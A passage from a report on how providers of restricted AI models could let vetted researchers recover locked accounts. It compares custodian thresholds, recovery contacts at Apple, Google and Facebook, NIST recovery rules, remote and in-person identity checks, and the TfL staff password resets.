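P(wrongful) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ

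C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j custodians from n. A genuine recovery fails if more than n − k custodians are unavailable, so the probability of failure is the same kind of sum, with u in place of q and j running from n − k + 1 to n.

| Approvals needed, out of 5 | Wrongful recovery | Failed recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
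| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

A single custodian would give 5% and 10%, so requiring three out of five is better on both counts. Few security measures improve both protection and convenience, and this one does so only because the errors of five people partly cancel.

Requiring four approvals instead of three cuts wrongful recoveries by about 0.11 percentage points but raises failed ones by about 7.3 points. If attacks were as common as genuine lockouts, a wrongful recovery would have to do about 65 times as much harm as a failed one to justify the fourth approval. Attacks are presumably much rarer than lockouts, which makes the required ratio even higher. The extra approval might still be justified for an account that opens a Red-level model, but it probably isn't for most researchers.

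### Custodians who fail together

All of these figures assume that the custodians are independent, but the ones a researcher would naturally choose aren't. If she picks five colleagues, they probably sign in through the same employer's system. If there is a further 1% chance that an intruder takes over that system, or the support desk that can reset all five accounts, the chance of wrongful recovery rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A higher threshold hardly helps, because one break-in gives the intruder all five approvals.

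Phones create similar links. Custodians who confirm by text message depend on their carriers, and several may use the same carrier. The researcher's lost phone may also have held the only list of which custodians to call.

A shared pretext does even more damage, because an impostor can tell every custodian the same story. Suppose one attempt in ten is convincing enough that each custodian has a 50% chance of believing it, and the other nine convince nobody. Each custodian is still fooled 5% of the time on average. But three or more of the five will believe a convincing story half the time, so the wrongful recovery rate is 5%, the same as with a single custodian. Requiring four approvals would reduce it to 1.9%, so a higher threshold helps more here than the independent model suggests.

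Each user's security also depends on the security of their trustees' accounts. *On the Security of Trustee-based Social Authentications* (Gong and Wang, 2014) models attackers who take over some accounts and use them to approve the recovery of others. Gong and Wang simulated these attacks on three real social networks, with everyone who had at least ten friends relying on trustees. Starting from 1,000 compromised accounts, an attacker could in some cases take over 100 to 1,000 times as many. Limiting how many people each user could serve as trustee for cut the expected number of victims by a factor of 10 to 100 in some cases. Gong and Wang also concluded that requiring approval from four trustees balanced security and usability better than requiring three.

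They assumed an attacker who knows everyone's trustees, and vetted researchers are a much smaller group than the users of a social network. But researchers who vouch for each other would form the same kind of network, and each compromised account would give the attacker access to a restricted model and help them compromise the next account.

### What trials of vouching found

*Fourth-Factor Authentication* (Brainard, Juels and colleagues, 2006) presents a system for companies whose staff sign in with a PIN and a hardware token. An employee who loses her token can phone or visit a colleague whom the company has registered as her helper. He signs in with his own token, gets a short code and tells it to her. She enters the code with her PIN and sets a temporary password that lasts a day or two. The helper can't get into her account unless he also learns her PIN.

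Much of the design guards against helpers who are too obliging. The helper must state how the person asking for help contacted him, and the system refuses if he picks email. Email comes first on the menu so that a careless choice ends in refusal. Brainard and colleagues rejected supervisors as helpers because the task could burden the supervisors and embarrass their staff, and chose peers instead. They worried that an attacker who compromised one helper could reach the accounts of the people he vouches for, then the accounts of the people they vouch for. Their suggested defences include requiring two helpers and suspending a person's right to vouch for others while she relies on a voucher. They built a prototype but reported no results from users.

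Schechter, Egelman and Reeder (2009), in *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know*, tested a system built to look like part of Microsoft's sign-in service, in which a user needed codes from three of four trustees. They asked 43 Hotmail users, who had named trustees months earlier, to collect the codes. Of the 19 who tried to reach a trustee, 17 collected enough codes, eight of them within 100 minutes. Counting everyone who opened the instructions, 17 of 30 succeeded, although someone who was locked out would try harder than a volunteer earning a software gift. One participant got only two codes because she asked by text message and two trustees refused, following the system's instructions.

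Participants' main difficulty was remembering their trustees. Thirteen of the 18 who obtained at least two codes had to ask the system who their trustees were.

The team then tested two kinds of impostor:

- Forged emails from a new account in the user's name drew codes from four of 89 trustees, or about 4%. Another 52 raised the matter with the user through some other channel. Schechter and colleagues estimated the chance of collecting three codes before a trustee raised the alarm at 0.019%.
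- Phone calls from someone close to the user, nearly always a spouse or a friend of five years or more, succeeded with 19 of 42 trustees, or 45%.

The invented 5% in the table above is therefore close to what a crude, impersonal attack achieved. At 45% per trustee, a caller would collect three of four codes about 24% of the time even if the calls were independent. Schechter and colleagues regard the phone result as an upper bound because the callers knew the victims well and nobody had told the trustees about their role in advance. But they ran the tests in 2008, before software could convincingly imitate a particular person's voice, so a stranger today may have some of the advantage that only a spouse had then.

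Schemes that hand out physical shares are slower. In the field study *I Need this Back, Later! (2018)*, 18 participants each gave five shares, on paper or plastic key tags, to people they trusted, and later tried to get three back. The study found the method practical but slow, with no significant difference between paper and tags. According to *SoK*, an August 2026 review of key recovery for cryptoassets by Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, collecting the shares could take days or weeks, and the participants were students.

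Only three of the 77 papers in that review tested their designs on users. Much more of the research proves that shares combine correctly than examines what custodians do when a frightened friend, or someone posing as one, contacts them.

### Recovery contacts at Facebook, Apple and Google

Facebook ran the best-known public version, which it launched as Trusted Friends in 2011 and redesigned as Trusted Contacts in 2013. A user chose three to five friends and needed codes from three of them. In 2022 Facebook told users it was ending the feature, and WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2022) noted that Facebook gave no reason. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether such schemes work.

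Apple and Google also offer recovery contacts, but one contact is enough to help a user recover her account. Apple's *Account recovery contact security* describes how she can name up to five. Her device encrypts a recovery key, sends the encrypted packet to a contact and gives Apple the key that unlocks it. Neither Apple nor the contact can read her data alone. To recover, she gets a code from the contact in person or by phone, and her new device fetches the packet from the contact's device and the unlocking key from Apple.

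Apple and the recovery contact each hold a part, but only the contact judges who is asking. Apple releases its part to whoever presents a secret supplied by the contact's device, provided its other checks pass. The most valuable check is whether the account is in active use. If it is, the claimant also needs a recent device passcode, so the owner's everyday use of her account helps protect it without her having to object to the claim.

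Google allows up to ten recovery contacts, according to *Add, manage & use recovery contacts*. The locked-out user gives one of them a number, and that contact has 15 minutes to pick it from three on a screen. A new contact can't help until seven days after accepting, which stops an intruder from adding an accomplice and using them at once. If Google still needs more evidence, it holds the account and notifies the owner. It also lets each person be a contact for at most 25 accounts, a mild form of the cap that Gong and Wang recommend.

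Google does not allow recovery contacts on accounts in its Advanced Protection Program, which is for people at high risk, or on Workspace accounts, which organisations manage. It doesn't explain why, but this suggests that Google considers confirmation from one friend too weak a safeguard for the accounts attackers want most.

An independent researcher with Anthropic's Defense Access may sign in through a Google account. If she has named ten recovery contacts there, any one of them may be able to help someone else reach her vetted account. Joining Google's Advanced Protection would remove that route, but she could no longer use those contacts to recover the account herself.

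### Who could serve for a vetted researcher

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists custodians among its published recovery methods. If one of them added a three-of-five scheme, the researcher could choose from several kinds of custodian, each with a different weakness.

Colleagues and long-standing collaborators can recognise a researcher and question her about shared work that no outsider knows about. They are also likely to be targets, and to share her employer's systems. Her employer has staff records and can ask her to appear in person, but its confirmation is only as reliable as its support desk, and a researcher who works alone has no employer.

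A professional body, such as one that accredits penetration testers, could vouch for her standing and would be independent of her workplace. But most of its staff would never have met her, so it would have to set up its own identity check, and it may not want the liability.

Unlike the account holder's friends, the developer's staff can consult the identity records from enrolment. But they don't know her, and the reasons for taking the decision away from a support desk apply to them too. Their approval makes more sense as a requirement on top of the custodians' than as one of the five votes, because an impostor who persuaded them, or a dishonest employee, would then still need the custodians.

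If recovery requires k of n custodians, each institution should hold fewer than k places, because otherwise a break-in there would be enough for a wrongful recovery. It should also hold no more than n − k, because otherwise an outage there would block every genuine recovery. With three of five, both rules limit an institution to two places. The researcher might choose two colleagues, a collaborator at another organisation, a relative and a professional body. The relative may know nothing about security, but an impostor with a story about an urgent work problem would need a different one for them.

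### Two administrators

Inside a firm, shared approval usually means that two administrators must agree before anyone replaces a vetted user's security key. With the same invented chances of 5% and 10%, and assuming the administrators are independent, the options compare as follows.

| Administrators | Approvals needed | Wrongful reset | No reset when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 10% |
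| 2 | 1 | 9.8% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.8% |

OpenAI recommends that a workspace have a second owner, which protects a firm from a lockout. But if either owner can act alone, an impostor also has a second person to try to deceive. Adding a third administrator and requiring two of the three to approve a recovery would protect the firm better against both lockouts and impostors than having a single owner.

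The software has to count two people, and not just two clicks, or a request may simply go back to the person who made it, as Amft and colleagues found at two sites. Administrators must also be unable to reset each other's sign-ins. Write A₁ and A₂ for control of the two administrators' accounts:

X ⇐ A₁ ∧ A₂

A₂ ⇐ A₁

If the first administrator can reset the second's account, an intruder who takes over the first account can supply both approvals. An intruder who controls a support desk that can reset both accounts can do the same. According to the cryptoasset review, officers who collude or are coerced can also satisfy a dual-control rule. For a firm that holds Red-level access, it would be sensible to require one approval from outside the IT department, such as from the manager of the testing team, who knows whether the user really lost a key.

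### Privacy, collusion and burden

Custodians learn that the researcher has something worth protecting, and an attacker who gets a list of them knows whom to approach. Mishra, Colombo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery with Apollo*, add that the list is socially awkward, because a close friend may resent being left off it and people may name custodians out of politeness instead of trust. If the threshold is fixed and public, an attacker also knows exactly how many people to win over.

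The list of custodians is hard to keep secret because users forget it. A service that reminds the researcher who her custodians are may also reveal them to an impostor, since she can't yet prove who she is. Apple avoids keeping a list, and learns of a contact only when that person starts to help. Mishra and colleagues propose Apollo, in which all of the user's contacts hold something that looks like a share, but only the chosen trustees hold real ones. As she gets back in touch with people after losing her devices, her new device tries combinations of shares until it has enough real ones. In their analysis, an attacker who could obtain shares from half of her contacts had less than a 0.1% chance of succeeding. Apollo is a research prototype, and for a vetted account it is probably simpler for the researcher to keep the list on paper at home.

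No threshold removes the risk that custodians will collude. Friends can fall out with the owner, and a former colleague could recruit two other custodians. Collusion comes up in 22 of the 77 systems that Becerra Sanchez and colleagues reviewed, and coercion in only eight, a count they consider a lower bound. Warning the owner and waiting before the recovery takes effect helps, because dishonest custodians can approve a request but can't stop her from objecting. Argent, a cryptocurrency wallet, requires approval from a majority of the owner's chosen guardians and then a 48-hour delay.

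This arrangement puts a burden on custodians, who gain nothing from it. They have to be reachable, remember what the role involves and be ready to refuse a friend who sounds desperate. Brainard and colleagues wanted each helper to accept the responsibility explicitly, and worried that vouching would become so routine that nobody checked. A researcher responding to an attack at night might not have time to find three custodians.

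The list of custodians also needs updating as people change jobs, phone numbers or loyalties. A service that counts approvals can remove a custodian immediately. With secret sharing, the old shares still rebuild the old secret, so the researcher has to replace the recovery key and give out new shares. She should do the same after every recovery, a step that many designs in the cryptoasset review leave out.

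## Proving identity again, remotely or in person

Custodians can help only a researcher who chose them before the lockout. A provider that checked a researcher's passport at enrolment can instead make her prove her identity again before it returns the account. This re-proofing needs no preparation from her and doesn't rely on her friends, phone company or mail provider.

### Matching the claimant to the person first vetted

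In a remote check, the claimant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Software then tests whether the document is genuine, whether both pictures show the same face, and whether the selfie shows a live person. A stranger can pass all three tests with their own passport and face, so the provider also has to compare the result with what it recorded at vetting to learn whether the claimant is the researcher it vetted.

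A matching name is weak evidence, because people share names and a forger can print any name on a card. A date of birth and document number help, although the number usually changes when the researcher renews the document, and a thief may have found both in leaked data. The enrolment selfie is much better evidence, because a forged card in the researcher's name would carry the impostor's photograph, and the impostor's face would match the card but not the selfie. Eric Council fooled a phone carrier with a forged card, but carriers typically have no picture of the customer to compare.

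Persona collects such pictures when it checks individuals for Anthropic. OpenAI requires repeated verification after a lapse in security settings, but this protects an account only if somebody compares the new scan with the old one. The developer has no earlier scan of most staff at a vetted firm, so their employer has to verify their identity again.

### What the US standard requires

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out rules for account recovery in volume SP 800-63B-4. NIST writes the guidelines for federal agencies, so they don't bind OpenAI or Anthropic, but they are a useful benchmark. They grade sign-in by authentication assurance level (AAL). AAL1 requires one factor, AAL2 requires two, and AAL3 also requires a credential that can't be copied, such as a hardware security key. A separate scale, the identity assurance level (IAL), grades the identity check.

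NIST recognises four recovery methods:

- Saved recovery codes. Each must contain at least 64 random bits, and the service replaces it after use.
- Issued recovery codes, which the service sends to an address it has already confirmed. A code lasts 10 minutes by text or phone call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post within the contiguous United States (30 days elsewhere).
- Recovery contacts, who receive a code on the user's behalf and get an extra 24 hours to pass it on.
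- Repeated identity proofing, at the same level as the first check. The service must confirm that the claimant's identity is consistent with the existing account.

A service may add its own method, such as a conversation with a support agent, but only after it has analysed the risk and documented the decision. The evidence it must demand depends on the account:

| Strongest sign-in on the account | Identity check at enrolment | What recovery takes |
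|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | None | One code of any type |
| AAL2 | Any, or none | Two codes obtained by different methods; or one code and a remaining sign-in factor; or repeated proofing, if the service proofed the user before |
| AAL3 | IAL1 or IAL2 | The same as for AAL2 |
| AAL3 | IAL3 | A biometric match with the sample taken in person at enrolment; the service may also ask for the original documents |

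An emailed code and a texted code don't count as two methods, because both are issued codes. Write R for a saved code, E for an issued one, C for a code from a contact, F for a remaining factor and V for repeated proofing. The rules for an account proofed at IAL1 or IAL2 are then:

X ⇐ (R ∧ E) ∨ (R ∧ C) ∨ (E ∧ C)

X ⇐ (R ∨ E ∨ C) ∧ F

X ⇐ V

NIST requires people to prove their identity again during account recovery only if they were originally verified at IAL3. Otherwise, repeating the identity check is an alternative to using recovery codes and is sufficient by itself. If a service offers this option, an account can be no safer than the repeat check, however well its owner guards the codes.

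OpenAI's recovery process, as published, would not meet this standard. A vetted individual needs one saved recovery key and a 48-hour wait, and NIST does not count waiting as evidence. OpenAI could close the gap by requiring an emailed code as well as the key. This would make the account no easier to break into, because the code would not work without the key. But a researcher who had lost both her mailbox and her other sign-in methods could not recover her account.

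NIST also requires the service to notify the user of every recovery and tell her how to object. The service must keep at least two notification addresses for her, and if it proofed her identity, it must have validated at least one of them then. For recovery at AAL3, it must also send a letter. An intruder who controls her email and phone can't delete the letter, but it could easily take longer than OpenAI's 48 hours to arrive, so it is more useful for revealing a theft than for preventing one.

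Reporting a lost key is easier than recovering an account because NIST asks for only one factor, such as a password. It reasons that leaving a stolen credential active usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake.

### The three identity levels

A companion volume, SP 800-63A-4, covers the identity check itself. It grades documents as fair, strong or superior. A student card may be fair evidence, a driving licence is typically strong, and superior evidence contains signed data that a computer can verify, such as the data on a passport's chip. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* set these minimums:

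| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One document, fair or better | One superior document, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair | Same as IAL2 |
| Place | Online or in person | Online or in person | In person, or at a kiosk that the service controls, with an agent watching |
| Link between person and document | A face comparison, or a code sent to an address tied to the document, among other options | A face comparison, a mailed code or a digital credential | A face or other biometric comparison |
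| Biometric sample kept for recovery | Not required | Not required | Required |

A passport counts as strong evidence at most if the service hasn't verified its signed data. The single photographed document that Anthropic asks an individual for would therefore meet the evidence rule for IAL1 but not for IAL2, though Persona may collect other evidence that satisfies the IAL2 rule.

### How well remote checks work

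Each of the three tests in a remote check catches a different fraud. Document validation catches forgeries, face matching catches someone using another person's genuine document, and the liveness test catches a picture or recording of the document owner's face. A strong result on one test does little to offset a weak result on another.

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security ran the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which tested commercial systems at a facility in Maryland.

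| Test | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to a document | 16 | 10 met every minimum threshold; 5 met the stricter goals |
| Validating the document | 7 | 1 met the security target and another met the usability target; none met both |
| Detecting a live face | 18 | Wide variation; the best system let no attack through |

Face matching did best. That phase had 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Some systems failed early because they could not crop the portrait from the card properly, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The hardest goal was to wrongly match fewer than 0.01% of impostors who resembled the real person in characteristics such as age and sex. Paravision says in *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals,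 Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* that it alone met this goal. Paravision has products to sell, but if its claim is true, the 15 other systems missed a goal that matters when an impostor targets one victim and can look for an accomplice who resembles her.

Document validation did badly in tests that used identity cards from Maryland and California along with fraudulent documents. Several systems were highly ineffective, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Meeting only one of the two targets is a modest achievement, because a system could avoid accepting forgeries by rejecting every document, or avoid turning away honest users by accepting every document. DHS left out the vendors' names, so a customer of Persona or any other company can't tell from the results how well that company's checks work. The vendors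 whose names have come out, including Incode and Microblink, have claimed success in this phase.

Liveness results varied widely by product. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes them as only slightly more encouraging than the document results. The best system, made by Identy.io, had an attack error rate of 0%, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. In the previous DHS exercise, four systems stopped every attack, while one failed on 88% of the attacks that used screens and printouts. The median was 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

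A system that scores 0% by stopping all 300 attacks in a test could still have a true error rate of about 1%, because a system with that rate would stop all 300 about once in 20 tests. The score also applies only to the kinds of attack tested. These exercises measured presentation attacks, in which someone holds something up to the camera. In an injection attack, software replaces the camera's picture with a synthetic video. A low error rate against printouts is therefore poor evidence that a system would stop an injected synthetic face. NIST treats protection against injection and altered media as separate controls.

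These weaknesses matter less for recovery than for enrolment if the provider kept the first selfie. Comparing the person with that selfie would expose a forged card even if the document test missed it, and the tested systems did best at face matching. NIST lets a service that has kept a good enough biometric sample or copy of the documents skip the document stage and only compare the person with that record. Security then depends mostly on the liveness test, because a vetted researcher's face is public if she has ever spoken at a conference.

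Suppose, with invented figures, that a check wrongly accepts 2% of impostors and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine users. It would turn away 11 researchers a year in a programme with 220 annual recoveries. If the provider allowed three independent attempts, almost every genuine user would get through, but an impostor's chance would rise to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

In practice the attempts are not independent. DHS found that error rates varied significantly between smartphones, so a researcher whose phone has a high error rate may fail three times for the same reason. An impostor, meanwhile, can change approach between attempts. A provider would do better to allow one retry on a different phone and then pass the case to a staff member. Eleven cases a year would take staff only a few hours.

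### Resetting 27,000 passwords in person

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport, verified the identity of all its staff again after an intrusion in 2024. Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair, then teenagers, had access to its systems from 31 August to 3 September. A senior officer of Britain's National Crime Agency, cited in *'Selfish Bravado' Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (Poireault, 2026), said the intruders had obtained a reset of two-factor authentication after several attempts. Both pleaded guilty in June 2026, and the judge sentenced each to five and a half years.

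On 12 September 2024, TfL announced an identity check for all staff. According to Cyber Daily's *TfL issues in-person password resets for its 30K staff* (2024), employees lost access to their accounts until they attended an appointment where someone verified their identity and reset their password. TfL expected to reset about 30,000 passwords. The National Crime Agency later said that all 27,000 staff had to go to a TfL office.

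Resetting the passwords remotely would have been risky, because TfL could not be sure who was reading its staff's messages, and the intruders had already obtained one reset by deception. Checking everyone in person allowed TfL to re-establish who held each account without relying on its compromised systems.

The cost of the resets is harder to determine because none of the following figures lists it separately. The agency reports £29 million in losses and recovery costs for the whole incident, which put 148 systems out of action. The sentencing remarks in *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) give the cost of repairs as about £25 million, excluding later measures against similar attacks. Poireault reports that TfL claims a further £10 million in lost income.

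By a rough estimate, the resets were a small part of the £29 million total. Suppose each reset took an hour of the employee's time, including travel, and 15 minutes of a checker's, and that an hour of either person's time cost £30. The 27,000 resets would then have cost about £1 million, or 3.5% of the total. The checking would have taken 6,750 hours, or about 17 working days for 50 people.

The Greater London Authority, the mayor's administration, was moving onto TfL's systems at the time of the attack and also had to reset staff accounts as an emergency measure. The GLA Oversight Committee's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that some of the authority's systems came back only a year later, although the committee doesn't blame the resets for that. The committee has asked to see TfL's independent review of the attack, very little of which is public.

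The case shows that an employer can recheck the identities of a large workforce in person, but not how accurate the checks were, because TfL has not said whether any impostors showed up or how many genuine employees the checkers turned away. TfL had advantages that an AI developer lacks, including offices across one city, staff records to check people against, and the authority to order its employees to come in.

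A vetted firm has most of those advantages. On the same assumptions, re-proofing all 75 users that Anthropic's Red Team Access allows would take about 19 hours of checking and cost less than £3,000. Re-proofing one locked-out employee would take minutes if she works near an office. Such a check would have blocked the alleged fraud at Clorox, provided the support desk could not have reset credentials any other way.

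### Where an independent researcher could go

IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, notes in its guide to account recovery that attacks in the physical world are much harder to scale than online ones. An impostor has to travel, show their face and risk arrest for each attempt. This would deter mass theft of accounts, but not necessarily an attacker who can pay someone else to take the risk, as the SEC's intruders did with Council.

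A researcher who works alone could go to several kinds of place to prove her identity, though none was set up for this purpose:

- Post offices have branches in most towns, and some already check identity documents for banks or governments. Their clerks are used to the task but handle many customers quickly, and may not recognise a good forgery.
- Notaries confirm that the person signing a paper is the one it names, and their certificates carry legal weight. A provider would have to verify that each certificate was genuine, perhaps from a country whose notaries it knows nothing about.
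- Embassies and consulates can check a passport against their own government's records, which makes them the strongest check on the document. They mostly serve their own citizens, often by appointment, and have no obligation to help a private company.
- A client or university that the researcher works with may know her face, but may have no procedure for vouching for someone who isn't on its staff.

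Each of them could confirm that a person matches a document, but none has access to the developer's enrolment record. A notary could correctly certify an impostor's real name, so the provider would still need to check the certified identity against that record itself.

Staff at the site can check that the claimant is physically present, while the provider checks that the claimant is the account holder. The staff would watch the claimant take a live photograph on equipment that the provider controls, and the provider would compare it with the enrolment selfie. The staff would only need to make sure that the camera was recording the person in front of it, which is much easier than spotting a forged passport. This would deal with printouts, masks and synthetic video. NIST's kiosk option for IAL3 works in a similar way, with an agent watching by video while built-in scanners read the documents.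 Setting up such a network for a few dozen recoveries a year would be expensive, so a provider would probably have to rent one that banks or governments already use.

### Who bears the burden

A check that works for most people may repeatedly fail for the same few. In remote checks, active liveness tests require the user to do something, such as turn her head, while passive tests only analyse the picture. An active test may be impossible for someone with limited movement, and a blind researcher may struggle to keep her face in the frame. Paravision, which sells a passive system, says DHS found higher error rates among older users on some active systems. Injury or surgery can also change a face enough that it no longer matches the enrolment selfie.

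Foreign researchers face other obstacles. The DHS document test used cards from only two US states, and software that struggled with those probably won't do better with a rarely seen national identity card. NIST also requires a service to check a government identifier against an authoritative or credible source, and in many countries an outside service may have no access to one. In-person checks are hardest for people who live far from a city or embassy, since the trip could take longer than the 48 hours that OpenAI's users wait.

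A researcher whose bag is stolen while she is travelling may lose her phone, security key and passport at once. She then cannot repeat the document check until she gets a new passport. Comparing her face with the enrolment selfie would help her most, because she would need only a borrowed phone.

NIST advises services to offer more than one way to reach IAL2, such as a live video session with a trained agent or a code mailed to a postal address that an official source has confirmed. NIST warns that relatives or close associates could intercept the letter. Each alternative is also another route into the account, so the provider could require a longer wait and notify a second person when someone uses one.

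### What the provider has to keep

Matching a claimant to the person first vetted requires a stored record of that person, and that record becomes a target. A user can replace a stolen password within minutes but can't replace her face. The TfL intruders gained access to the names and contact details of about seven million customers, according to CTV News' *UK court jails young hackers for London transport cyberattack*. An intruder in a store of vetting records could learn who has access to restricted cyber models and see their faces and identity documents.

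Keeping records puts everyone enrolled at risk, while few people benefit in a given year. In a programme of 10,000 vetted individuals with between 22 and 220 lockouts a year, the provider would keep between 45 and 450 records for each one it used that year.

When an outside company holds the identity records, a researcher's passport is stored apart from her conversations with the model, so one break-in is less likely to expose both. But OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, so one company holds identity data for two rival programmes. Protecting the records from tampering matters as much as keeping them secret, because someone who could replace the researcher's enrolment selfie with their own would pass every later comparison.

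A provider can keep less than a full scan. A face template, the set of measurements that software uses for matching, reveals less than a photograph, but a human reviewer can't check a disputed match against it. The document's number and issuing country would be enough to recognise the same passport, but not a renewed one or a person who has lost theirs. If the provider deletes everything except a name and date of birth, a repeat check will show little more than that the claimant has a document with the right details. The provider would then be relying on document validation, which has had poor results.

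NIST requires services to keep a biometric sample at IAL3, partly for account recovery. At lower levels, services can choose whether to keep one. Services that record video sessions must tell applicants, get their consent, and publish how long they keep the recordings and how they delete them.

Providers could let vetted individuals choose whether their selfies are kept on file. Someone who agreed to this could recover her account through a face comparison. Otherwise she would depend on her spare key and recovery codes, and if she lost those too, she would have to apply again as a new user. The provider would have to explain this at enrolment, since a deleted selfie can't be brought back after a lockout.
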